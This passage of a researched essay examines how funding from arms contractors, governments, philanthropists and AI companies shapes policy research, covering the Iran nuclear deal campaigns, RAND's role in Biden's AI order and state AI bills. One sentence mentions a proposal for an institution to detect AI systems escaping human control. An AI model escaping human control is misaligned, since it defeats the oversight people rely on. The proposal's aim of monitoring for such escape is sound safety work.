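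The first way funding can change what researchers say is censorship. A former senior researcher at one of the 45 think tanks told Egeland and Pelopidas that a director had cancelled an entire project under pressure from the think tank's main funder. The researcher resigned. Another interviewee had worked for a think tank that went bankrupt when its largest donor, the government of a country protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, withdrew its money. The interviewee was sure the government did this because the think tank had criticized deterrence. Egeland and Pelopidas regard such cases as rare, and each of these two rests on the account of one person who left or lost a job.

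Self-censorship means avoiding a topic or softening a conclusion because a funder might object, without being asked to. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. One of them, asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, answered "all the time". The grant managers described the same behaviour. The contractor's manager hoped that grantees would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former manager at a foreign ministry said of a disloyal grantee, "The recipient knows they might not be funded next time around". This is better evidence than the stories of censorship, because both groups described it and neither had much to gain by admitting it.

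The analysts disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought it gave researchers more freedom. Another found that pleasing several donors meant reducing every argument to a bland consensus. A third worked at a think tank with close ties to one main funder but felt fairly secure, because the funder could not easily withdraw the money. The length of a grant may therefore matter as much as the number of donors.

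The remaining mechanism is perspective filtering. Egeland and Pelopidas cite historical research on how NATO handled nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate after a nuclear war. In the 1980s, NATO administrators agreed to stall funding for studies of the theory and took it off their list of subjects worth sponsoring, although scientists had not settled the question. This did not require any researcher to alter a finding. More recently, one foreign ministry funded cautious arms control thinkers and tried to avoid funding supporters of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

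*Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas's shorter account of the study, ranks filtering as the most important of the three. Donors seldom put pressure on an analyst, but every grant helps determine who gets hired, which research groups grow and which institutes survive. One interviewee argued that a funder who chooses the questions shapes the whole debate without having to supply any answers. Filtering also affects people who refuse the money. *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* takes nothing from these companies or governments, but its writers have to argue with researchers in a field that such funding helped to build.

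This ranking is plausible, but it is a judgement, since 13 interviews cannot measure the size of any of the three effects. Egeland and Pelopidas chose the interviewees to discover how influence might work, not to represent the whole field. Some interviewees suggested others, and people who are unhappy with think tanks may well know one another, so the sample may overrepresent them.

Egeland and Pelopidas also left donors who favour disarmament for later research. They call that money tiny by comparison, but this is an impression from interviews, earlier studies and donor lists, and they did not add up the amounts. The omission matters because an analyst funded by Ploughshares may be as reluctant to praise a new missile as one funded by Lockheed Martin is to criticise it. Their own research programme in Paris accepts that both kinds of donor create a conflict of interest, and refuses money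 from both weapons interests and antinuclear activists. The European Research Council paid for the study. Most of the governments behind that council are on the list of 39, but Egeland and Pelopidas did not count money that governments give through research councils.

Others who have traced contractors' money are also cautious about causation. In an article for Responsible Statecraft (2021), researchers who had traced millions of dollars to think tanks acknowledged that they did not know how the money had influenced the work. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and what think tanks recommended on the war in Ukraine, but did not try to establish that the funding caused the recommendations. Companies may give to think tanks that already want to send more weapons.

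### How a field can shift when nobody changes their mind

A simple example shows how much effect filtering alone can have. Suppose ten institutes each publish ten reports a year, and four of the institutes favour policy A. A donor who also favours policy A gives those four enough money to double their output.

| | Reports for policy A | Other reports | Share for policy A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
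| Before the grants | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| After the donor doubles the output of the four | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| If a second donor also doubles the output of the other six | 80 | 120 | 40% |

The share of reports favouring Policy A has risen from about four in ten before the grants to nearly six in ten afterwards, though no analyst has changed their mind. If asked about donor pressure, the analysts would truthfully say there was none.

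An official who counted institutes instead of reports would still find four out of ten in favour, but officials rarely have a full list of institutes and tend to read what reaches their desks. To restore the original balance, a second donor would have to pay for 60 extra reports, compared with the first donor's 40. But if policy A is better and the field had neglected it, the first donor has improved what officials read. Carnegie's defenders would describe its support for Ashton Carter's work on Soviet weapons this way.

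### Company gifts and comments to regulators

Researchers can more easily separate filtering from changed opinions if they can follow the same donor and recipient over several years. American federal agencies provide the records for this, because they generally have to publish proposed rules and invite public comments before making them final.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' foundations. The data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. The study compared each pair of company and nonprofit across years, so a drug company's general habit of giving to health charities could not explain the results.

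The company and the nonprofit were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule after a gift, in the same year or the next. The chance for any given pair was still small, rising from roughly 1.8 to 3.1 in a thousand. In the strictest version of the test, gifts made after the comments showed no such link, which counts against the idea that the two organisations simply grew interested in the same subjects at about the same time.

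The nonprofit's comments also became more like the company's, by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation compared with the same pair's other comments. This change is small, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. Bertrand and colleagues checked whether the nonprofits were using similar words to argue the opposite case and found no sign of it, but they also found no sign in the same check that the two sets of comments had become closer in tone.

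When a company's recent grantee also commented on a proposed rule, the agency's explanation of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment, and some agencies cited the company more often. This suggests that regulators paid the company more attention, though the study did not measure changes to the rules themselves.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. One, which they call the "comments-for-sale" view, is that nonprofits change their position for money. They give the example of the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, which received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, as the company's donations doubled, the branch sent state regulators comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The branch's director later said the money had clearly depended on supporting the utilities.

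In the "facilitation" view, a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it and helps them speak. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to make home loans available to poorer families. The next year, both objected that a proposed mortgage rule would make borrowing harder. The institute had its own good reason to object, because large down payments exclude poorer buyers. Facilitation is another name for perspective filtering. It can also mislead a regulator who does not know about the gift and takes the nonprofit's comment as independent support.

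The researchers doubt that facilitation is the full explanation, because a company would have to time its gifts to when a nonprofit happened to agree with it especially closely. The change in wording is small and uncertain, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. The increase in joint commenting is much better established, but it fits either explanation.

Two further results suggest caution about applying this to think tanks. Gifts seemed to have less effect on research and policy organisations than on other nonprofits, though the evidence for the difference is marginal. In an earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues also estimated that only 6.3 per cent of corporate giving may be politically motivated. That is still two and a half times what the companies gave each year through political action committees, the legal route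 for their donations to candidates.

### Drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence, because many trials address similar questions with different sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to draw favourable conclusions overall. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would.

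Poor methods did not explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies did as well as other studies on the standard checks, and better at keeping people unaware of who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

A company can get favorable published results from well-run trials by testing its drug against a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work, which would be a harmless kind of filtering. The review cannot show how much each practice contributes.

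Authors have more freedom in what they conclude in policy research than in drug trials. Readers can compare a trial's conclusion with the number of patients who recovered, which has to be reported, but no such number can settle whether a new missile would deter China. On the other hand, a drug company may earn billions from a single successful trial, while Lockheed Martin gains little from any one think tank report and has less reason to interfere with it. The Cochrane review therefore makes bias in sponsored policy research more believable, but its percentages do not apply to that research.

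### AI companies and AI research

Studies of AI policy have so far concentrated on companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered.

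Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13, and academic capture in 10. In academic capture, companies influence research by paying for it or by providing the computing power it needs. Companies' control of information came up in 9 interviews, and their influence on the media in 7. Three interviewees thought that think tanks faced pressures similar to those on universities.

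A former congressional aide described filtering, saying that companies support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and so don't have to pay anyone to change their mind. Others mentioned professorships, seats on advisory boards and grants that free academics from teaching. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of corporate critics at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

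Wei and colleagues counted what experts considered important, not how often it happens, and the list they showed the experts may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The study excluded donors other than companies. One interview was with grantmakers at a technology foundation, but the questions were about industry. RAND carried out the study with gifts from supporters whom the paper does not name. If an AI company's money might affect what a university studies, those gifts might also have affected what RAND studied.

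More recent studies use larger collections of documents. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, analysed news articles about major international AI events. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is useful for listing companies' tactics, but it rarely shows whether a tactic changed anyone's research.

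*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers from five AI companies with papers from six leading American universities between 2020 and March 2025. The companies' generative AI papers received far more citations per paper, and their lead was even greater in total citations for safety and reliability research. The two groups also focused on different topics. A reader who starts with the most cited safety research will therefore see more of what companies choose to study, much as the official in the example sees more reports for policy A. The companies' better access to the newest models may partly explain both differences.

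Research on social media offers the closest thing to a direct measurement of filtering. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the papers in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, most of them undisclosed. A small group of scientists with long-lasting industry relationships accounted for the pattern. Their papers received more attention from other academics, policymakers and the press. Papers with industry ties were also less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features, which a regulator would most want to know about. This is a correlation, and it may arise because companies prefer scientists who already study individual users, or because the data they share is better suited to such studies.

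*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for AI policy, and its results are more reassuring. The researchers examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test the fear that companies win by flooding regulators with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators.

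But they sorted commenters by type of organisation and did not look at who funded them. A nonprofit that depends on grants from an AI company or from Coefficient Giving counts as civil society either way. *Hall of Mirrors* found that corporate influence came through this kind of organisation. A small cluster of organisations also produced more than half of all commenters' self-citations, so a donor who funds a few prolific groups could affect much of what regulators read.

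### Donors with nothing to sell

None of these studies tests philanthropic funding. A contractor can profit from a favourable report even if it is wrong, but a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing from false advice on how to do it, and so has a reason to pay for honest answers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an institution to detect AI systems escaping human control, recommends relying mainly on philanthropic money because it can be independent of the companies being monitored. It also acknowledges that philanthropists are not democratically accountable and can change their priorities quickly.

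The incentive to pay for honest answers is weaker when the question is whether the cause deserves the money at all. Moskovitz and Tuna would benefit from learning that the danger from AI was small, since they could spend the money on something else, but their grantees and many of the staff who advise them would lose their jobs. A researcher who suspected that the danger was small would have to consider this before publishing. Donors with shares in AI companies also have a commercial interest, even if they have promised the proceeds to charity.

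Self-censorship depends on what the researcher fears losing, whatever the donor's motive. A think tank with dozens of corporate donors can survive the loss of one. An AI safety group that gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving may not survive losing that grant, so the pressure could be greater even if nobody at Coefficient Giving intends it. A foundation with a mission is also more likely than a corporate donor to read the reports it funds. A grant manager at a weapons contractor told Egeland and Pelopidas that he or she was not very interested in the research and mainly wanted to improve the company's image.

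There are examples on both sides. MacArthur did not sell weapons, but it still turned down Reppy and Kelleher's work on abolition. Geoffrey Irving signed the public attack on Anthropic, which suggests that at least one Coefficient Giving grantee felt free to criticise a company linked to the donors. Criticism by grantees of the donors' own beliefs about AI would be stronger evidence.

Perspective filtering applies fully to philanthropists, because it requires only a donor with preferences and enough money to affect what gets published. It is also reasonable to expect some self-censorship wherever one donor dominates. There is much less evidence that philanthropists buy particular conclusions, as the Florida utility appears to have done.

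### A study that could settle it

Funders could learn more about whether their money changes what researchers say if they awarded some grants by lottery. Each funder would still approve the proposals it clearly wanted and reject those it clearly did not, and would draw lots only among the rest. The nuclear consortium had far more applicants than awards, so it probably had many proposals that were hard to rank.

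Before the draw, applicants would state in confidence what they planned to study and their views on specific questions, such as whether governments should license AI developers. The funder would never see the answers. Three years later, the researchers running the study would ask the applicants the same questions again, and readers who did not know who had won would classify everything the applicants had published. If the winners' confidential views had moved towards the donor's and the losers' had not, the grants had changed minds. If nobody's views had moved but the winners had published far more, or many of the losers had left the field, the grants had filtered which researchers stayed and published.

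A second draw could test for self-censorship. Half the winners would receive five years of money that the donor could neither withdraw nor renew, and the other half would have to reapply every year. If the two groups expressed the same views in confidence, but those on yearly grants published fewer conclusions the donor would dislike, the most likely reason would be fear of losing the next grant.

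The study would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 57 per cent. At 12 awards a round, the nuclear consortium would take 11 rounds to fund that many winners, so several funders would have to take part. Ideally they would include a government and a weapons contractor, to allow a direct comparison with philanthropists, but a contractor that gives money to improve its image has little reason to agree.

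Researchers could use existing records to run a cheaper but less conclusive test. They could match the AI comments that Tran and colleagues collected with the grant lists of philanthropists and AI companies, then check whether a group's comments moved closer to a donor's published positions after a grant. They could also track what MacArthur's former grantees wrote after the foundation left the nuclear field. If the grantees began to write more about abolition, they had probably been holding back. If they stopped writing about nuclear weapons altogether, the foundation had mattered mainly by keeping them in the field.

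## Whether donor-funded work has changed policy

A grant can change policy without changing a researcher's opinions if it pays for work that officials later use. Donors like to say this has happened, and so do their opponents, who want someone to blame. Both usually argue from timing, concluding that a foundation-funded campaign worked because the government then did what the campaigners wanted.

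A better test is to start from the decision and trace who had the idea, who wrote the text, and who supplied the votes or the signature. Donors may have contributed to one of these steps but not the others. Dated drafts and emails can sometimes show that wording in a law came from a grantee's paper. A resemblance between the two is weaker evidence, because officials and grantees read the same reports, and the official may have had the idea first.

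The test also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the money. Congress would probably still have passed a law similar to Nunn-Lugar, but somewhat later. When a vote decides the matter, the estimate can be fairly exact, because it depends on how many legislators would have had to switch sides and whether the donors' grantees could have persuaded that many.

Cases in which donors lost get less attention than cases in which they won, but they are just as informative. If the losing side spent more, money alone did not decide the outcome. If a foundation succeeds only when the president already agrees with it, the president's opinion probably matters more than the grants.

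### Unofficial talks with Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to shrink its stock of enriched uranium, keep enrichment far below weapons grade and admit more inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. Private donors had been working towards such a deal since 2002, when the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation, and the United Nations Association of the USA began unofficial "track-two" talks between Americans and Iranians. The effort became a separate organisation in 2009 under William Luers, a retired ambassador, according to the Fund's *Iran Project*. The organisation's leaders also briefed members of Congress and the National Security Council.

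The cost was small, at $4.3 million according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Gestating an Iran Deal*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. The Iranians whom the former diplomats got to know included Mohammad Javad Zarif, later Iran's chief nuclear negotiator. Stephen Heintz, the foundation's president, said in the April 2015 article *Philanthropy and the Iran Nukes Deal* that donors had supported "something that wouldn't otherwise have happened". He was referring to the unofficial talks, and claimed only a meaningful contribution to the agreement itself.

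The American and Iranian governments had their own channel before they reached the interim agreement of November 2013. Associated Press' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013) revealed that their officials had met in secret over the previous year and had not told even Israel until two months before the agreement. Oman's government, not a foundation, had helped bring them together. Zarif took charge of the negotiations because Iranians had elected a new president that summer. He would have had the job without his years of conversation with Americans, though they may have made him easier to deal with.

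Brodsky, a critic of the agreement, goes further than Heintz and argues that the Obama administration adopted the Iran Project's blueprint. In 2008 Luers and two colleagues publicly proposed that Iran enrich uranium on its own soil in a plant it ran jointly with other governments. But the 2015 agreement included no such plant, and Iran instead kept its national programme and accepted limits on it. Both the proposal and the agreement allowed Iran to go on enriching, but Iran had been demanding that for years, so American officials did not need a foundation to suggest it.

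### Money on both sides

The campaign over the Iran nuclear agreement is easier to measure. Congress had given itself time to review the deal and could vote to reject it, but President Obama would have vetoed a rejection. Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *AIPAC pours money into killing the Iran deal* (2015) explains that opponents would then have needed two thirds of both houses. Supporters therefore needed only a little over a third of the votes in one house to preserve the deal.

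The Ploughshares Fund coordinated many supporters of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. It has said that it led a strategy group on Iran and had funded about an eighth of the group's members over five years. In 2015 it gave the most, $576,500, to J Street, a liberal pro-Israel organisation that lobbied for the deal. InfluenceWatch, citing the Associated Press, also lists $282,500 for the Arms Control Association, more than $281,000 for the National Iranian American Council, $225,000 for Brookings and $182,500 for the Atlantic Council, though some of this money paid for nuclear work unrelated to Iran. RAND received $40,000 for articles analysing parts of the agreement, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

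Several wealthy donors funded groups that opposed Obama's Iran diplomacy. JTA's *Top Jewish Republicans fund FDD, Iran sanctions think tank* (2013) identifies the three largest donors to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that argued for sanctions, as Home Depot co-founder Bernard Marcus, hedge fund manager Paul Singer and casino owner Sheldon Adelson. Singer and another hedge fund manager, Richard Perry, provided more than a third of the revenue of The Israel Project, an advocacy group, in the year to September 2013. Type Investigations' *Billionaires Attacking Obama's Iran Diplomacy* (2015) describes Perry as a supporter of Hillary Clinton, so the opposition was not purely Republican.

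United Against Nuclear Iran, which campaigned for tougher sanctions, got more than three quarters of its 2013 revenue from a foundation run by Adelson and his wife and from trusts linked to the investor Thomas Kaplan, according to a tax filing obtained for Type Investigations' *Document Reveals Billionaire Backers Behind UANI* (2015). One of Kaplan's mining companies had cited a possible nuclear confrontation with Iran as a reason to invest in silver. By the standard critics apply to AI safety donors with Anthropic shares, this is a conflict of interest worth disclosing. It is poor evidence of motive, though, because few people would spend $843,000 on advocacy in the hope of moving the world silver price.

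The most expensive part of the campaign was television advertising by Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran, a group set up by the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobby. The group planned to spend $20 million to $40 million, compared with J Street's $5 million, according to WYSU (2015), a public radio station. Militarist Monitor's *AIPAC Spent $14.5 Million on TV Ads during Iran Deal Debate* gives that figure as a confirmed minimum, based on more than 700 broadcasting disclosures. The group did not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from Adelson, Singer or Kaplan.

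| Side | Money | Period | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For | The Iran Project | Up to 2015 | $4.3 million | Philanthropy Roundtable |
| For | Ploughshares' Iran campaign, mostly Rockefeller money | From 2010 | $4 million | Philanthropy Roundtable |
| For | J Street's campaign | 2015 | $5 million | WYSU |
| Against | Marcus, Singer and Adelson to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies | 2008–2011 | About $16 million | JTA |
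| Against | Kaplan trusts to United Against Nuclear Iran | 2013 | $843,000 | Type Investigations |
| Against | Adelson foundation to United Against Nuclear Iran | 2013 | $500,000 | Type Investigations |
| Against | Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran, broadcast advertising only | July–September 2015 | At least $14.5 million | Militarist Monitor |

The rows cover different years and may count some money twice, since Ploughshares funded J Street. The Nation's *Meet the Billionaire Funders of the Anti-Diplomacy Lobby* makes the gap look larger, with about $75 million a year for two hardline groups and $9.4 million for four that favoured diplomacy. Those figures are whole budgets, and AIPAC lobbies on much besides Iran, but the opponents spent more on any of these measures.

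### How many votes the money could have moved

On 10 September 2015, 58 senators voted to bring a resolution rejecting the Iran nuclear agreement to a final vote, two fewer than needed. The other 42, all Democrats or independents allied with them, blocked it. The next day, 269 House members voted against approving the agreement, 19 short of two thirds of those voting.

Two more senators voting against the Iran nuclear agreement would have forced Obama to use his veto. Overriding it would have taken nine more senators and 19 more members of the House. Ploughshares' chair, Mary Lloyd Estrin, wrote that civil society had played an "absolutely critical role" in "tipping the scales". This could be true of avoiding a veto, which depended on only two senators, because J Street had been sending former officers and diplomats to see those who were wavering. It is much harder to believe of the agreement's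 survival, because enough Democrats supported the agreement that it could have survived several defections. In defending its record, Ploughshares did not name any senator its grantees had won over.

The opponents got less for their money. Clifton, who reported the advertising figures, credits AIPAC with persuading only four Senate Democrats to break with their party. Even that may overstate its influence, because one of the four, Robert Menendez, had been fighting the White House over Iran for years.

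The same donors may have had more effect earlier, when they were pressing for sanctions. Kaplan said in 2014 that United Against Nuclear Iran had "done more to bring Iran to heel than any other private sector initiative". If sanctions drove Iran to negotiate, as Obama's officials often argued, these donors helped bring about an agreement they opposed. But the Senate approved sanctions on Iran's central bank by 100 votes to none in 2011, which suggests that senators needed little persuading.

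### Rhodes and the "echo chamber"

In May 2016 The New York Times Magazine published a profile of Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, who had led the White House's public campaign for the Iran nuclear agreement. "We created an echo chamber," he said, and he named Ploughshares among the outside groups that had helped. Republicans took this as a confession, and the House Oversight Committee called a hearing on "White House Narratives on the Iran Nuclear Deal", which Rhodes refused to attend.

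Ploughshares replied that it had built a network of respected experts whose work was based on years of technical research, and that opponents who had "vastly outspent" its side were now trying to discredit everyone involved. Both sides could be right, since experts may sincerely favour an agreement and still repeat the White House's arguments because it briefs them well.

Rhodes said the message started in the White House and outside groups passed it on. By his account, the government was using the donors' grantees, and the donors had not bought its policy. Critics misread him when they quoted him as proof of Ploughshares' power over Obama.

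Ploughshares' failures support the same conclusion. During the same years, it opposed Obama's plan to spend about $1 trillion on new nuclear weapons, and the plan went ahead. Ploughshares had much the same experts and access as when it supported the Iran agreement, but Obama wanted that agreement and was also committed to the weapons.

The Portland Press Herald carried an Associated Press report that Ploughshares gave National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 in 2015 for reporting on subjects that included Iran's nuclear programme. Ploughshares' records show at least $700,000 in funding for NPR since 2005. NPR said that a "rigorous editorial firewall" protected its coverage and that the grant carried no conditions beyond the broad subject. Ploughshares' president, Joseph Cirincione, spoke about the Iran negotiations on NPR at least twice in 2015, and NPR mentioned the funding in only one of those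 appearances.

Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, said that NPR had refused his repeated requests to be interviewed as a counterweight to a Democrat who supported the Iran nuclear deal. NPR had no record of the requests and listed several prominent Republicans it had put on air. Ploughshares had funded NPR for ten years, so it is unlikely that it bought a particular line in 2015. The grants did pay for attention to a subject the donor cared about, which is a form of perspective filtering. Comparing NPR's guests with those of a similar broadcaster that took no such money would show whether the funding also affected who was invited on air.

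### The withdrawal and after

President Trump pulled out of the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, shortly after Mike Pompeo became secretary of state and John Bolton became national security adviser. Militarist Monitor's *United Against Nuclear Iran* reports that a group closely connected to United Against Nuclear Iran had paid Bolton $165,000 between September 2015 and his appointment. It also points to Sheldon Adelson's links with both Bolton and Trump.

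The payments are consistent with a donor supporting someone who already agreed. Bolton had called for bombing Iran in The New York Times in March 2015, six months before the payments began. Trump had campaigned against the agreement in 2016, long before he hired Bolton. The opponents' donors got the policy they wanted, but through an election that depended on many other things. If any of their spending affected the outcome, it was probably their support for Republican candidates.

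Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. New talks opened in April 2025, and Trump chose Steve Witkoff, a billionaire property developer and friend, to lead the American side (Gambrell and Vahdat, 2025). As the negotiator, Witkoff could influence policy directly, without going through a foundation or think tank. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions, and in October Iran declared itself no longer bound by the agreement, which had therefore collapsed before the 2026 war.

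Donors who supported the 2015 Iran nuclear deal provided contacts and arguments, and may have secured the two or three votes that spared Obama from having to use his veto. The deal's central idea and text did not come from them. Donors who opposed the deal failed to win the votes they needed, and the later withdrawal was Trump's own idea.

### RAND and Biden's order on AI

The path from grant to policy text is shorter in AI than in nuclear nonproliferation. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order whose fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which few if any models had reached at the time.

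In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for that section. A RAND spokesman described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him describing this as ordinary work for an organization that does research and shares it. According to the Washington Examiner, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key executive action due the following week.

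Nobody disputes that RAND contributed, but people disagree about how much. The White House or RAND could settle the question by publishing the drafts.

In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The match is good, but Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when the order was well advanced, so he may have been recommending what he knew the White House already planned. Leading AI companies had also promised the White House in July to test their models and share information about risks, so part of the section turned existing promises into duties.

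Cruz linked the drafting to $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. His claims about personal ties were better supported, as Matheny was then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and sat on Horizon's board.

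Judging what would have happened without the $16 million also requires looking at older grants. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) used records requests to show that Matheny, while working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, hired Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Both men came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so no donor was paying him at the time.

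If RAND had sent nothing, Buchanan and his colleagues would probably have written a reporting rule themselves, perhaps with different details. The donor contributed more by paying, years earlier, for a centre where people who thought this way could build careers. That influence does not fit the accusation that a $16 million grant bought a section of an executive order.

Members of both parties were uneasy about the same circle of researchers. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the AI Safety Institute. They complained that the agency had not explained how it would choose outside groups to fund, and warned that AI safety research often lacked criticism from other experts. News reports identified RAND as a likely recipient of the funding. The committee leaders were questioning the quality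 of a field that donors had largely built, but their letter concerned government money going to RAND and has no bearing on who wrote the order.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within fifteen months of its signing, but its computing threshold survived. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that laws in California and New York, a bill passed in Illinois and a 2026 draft in Congress all define the most advanced models by the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The public record does not show who proposed that number. If a RAND employee did, it may be the most durable text that a safety donor has paid for.

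The idea of federal testing also came back, for reasons that had little to do with grants. In June 2026 Trump signed an order letting some developers voluntarily show models to the government before release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change of mind to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Years of donor-funded warnings had not persuaded these officials, though the warnings may have given them a policy to adopt.

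### California and New York

By custom, outside groups in California can openly sponsor a bill, meaning they propose it, help write it and campaign for it. This makes a bill's text much easier to trace than RAND's drafts. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which belongs to a network co-founded by Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety several million dollars.

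The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Wiener made concessions in August 2024, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes of this kind and gave the amended bill lukewarm support. The legislature passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them.

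Donors had helped supply both the idea and the text of SB 1047, but the bill failed. Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts whose three leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report favoured requiring companies to disclose more. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third was the Secure AI Project, led by Nick Beckstead, a former programme officer at Open Philanthropy.

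In New York, Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

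| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Highest fine | 30 per cent of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

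The provisions that survived require companies to publish or report information, while most of those that could have stopped a release or cost a company a great deal of money were dropped. Industry lobbying would have produced roughly this result, but so would Cuéllar's group and a cautious governor, and Newsom had given his own reasons for the veto.

Without the donor-funded sponsors, California might well have had no such law in 2025. Other legislators were writing AI bills on deepfakes and discrimination, while the sponsors brought Wiener a detailed plan for addressing catastrophic risk. The veto of the resulting bill led to the expert group, whose report led to SB 53. This is the clearest case of donors supplying an idea and much of the first text. There is no similar evidence that they secured the votes, which came from large majorities in legislatures where Democrats already wanted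 to regulate technology companies.

The cost of these campaigns is unknown because several groups on both sides can lobby without naming their donors. The large election funds came later. Leading the Future made Bores its main target only after the legislature had passed his bill.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026 with a requirement for independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York had both dropped such a requirement.

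### Attempts to override the states

Companies that lost fights over state AI laws asked Congress to override those laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that November. House Republicans considered adding an override to the annual defence bill. Belanger reports in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025) that other Republicans objected, and that Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said the party would look for "other places" to pass it. Trump then issued an order against state AI laws in December.

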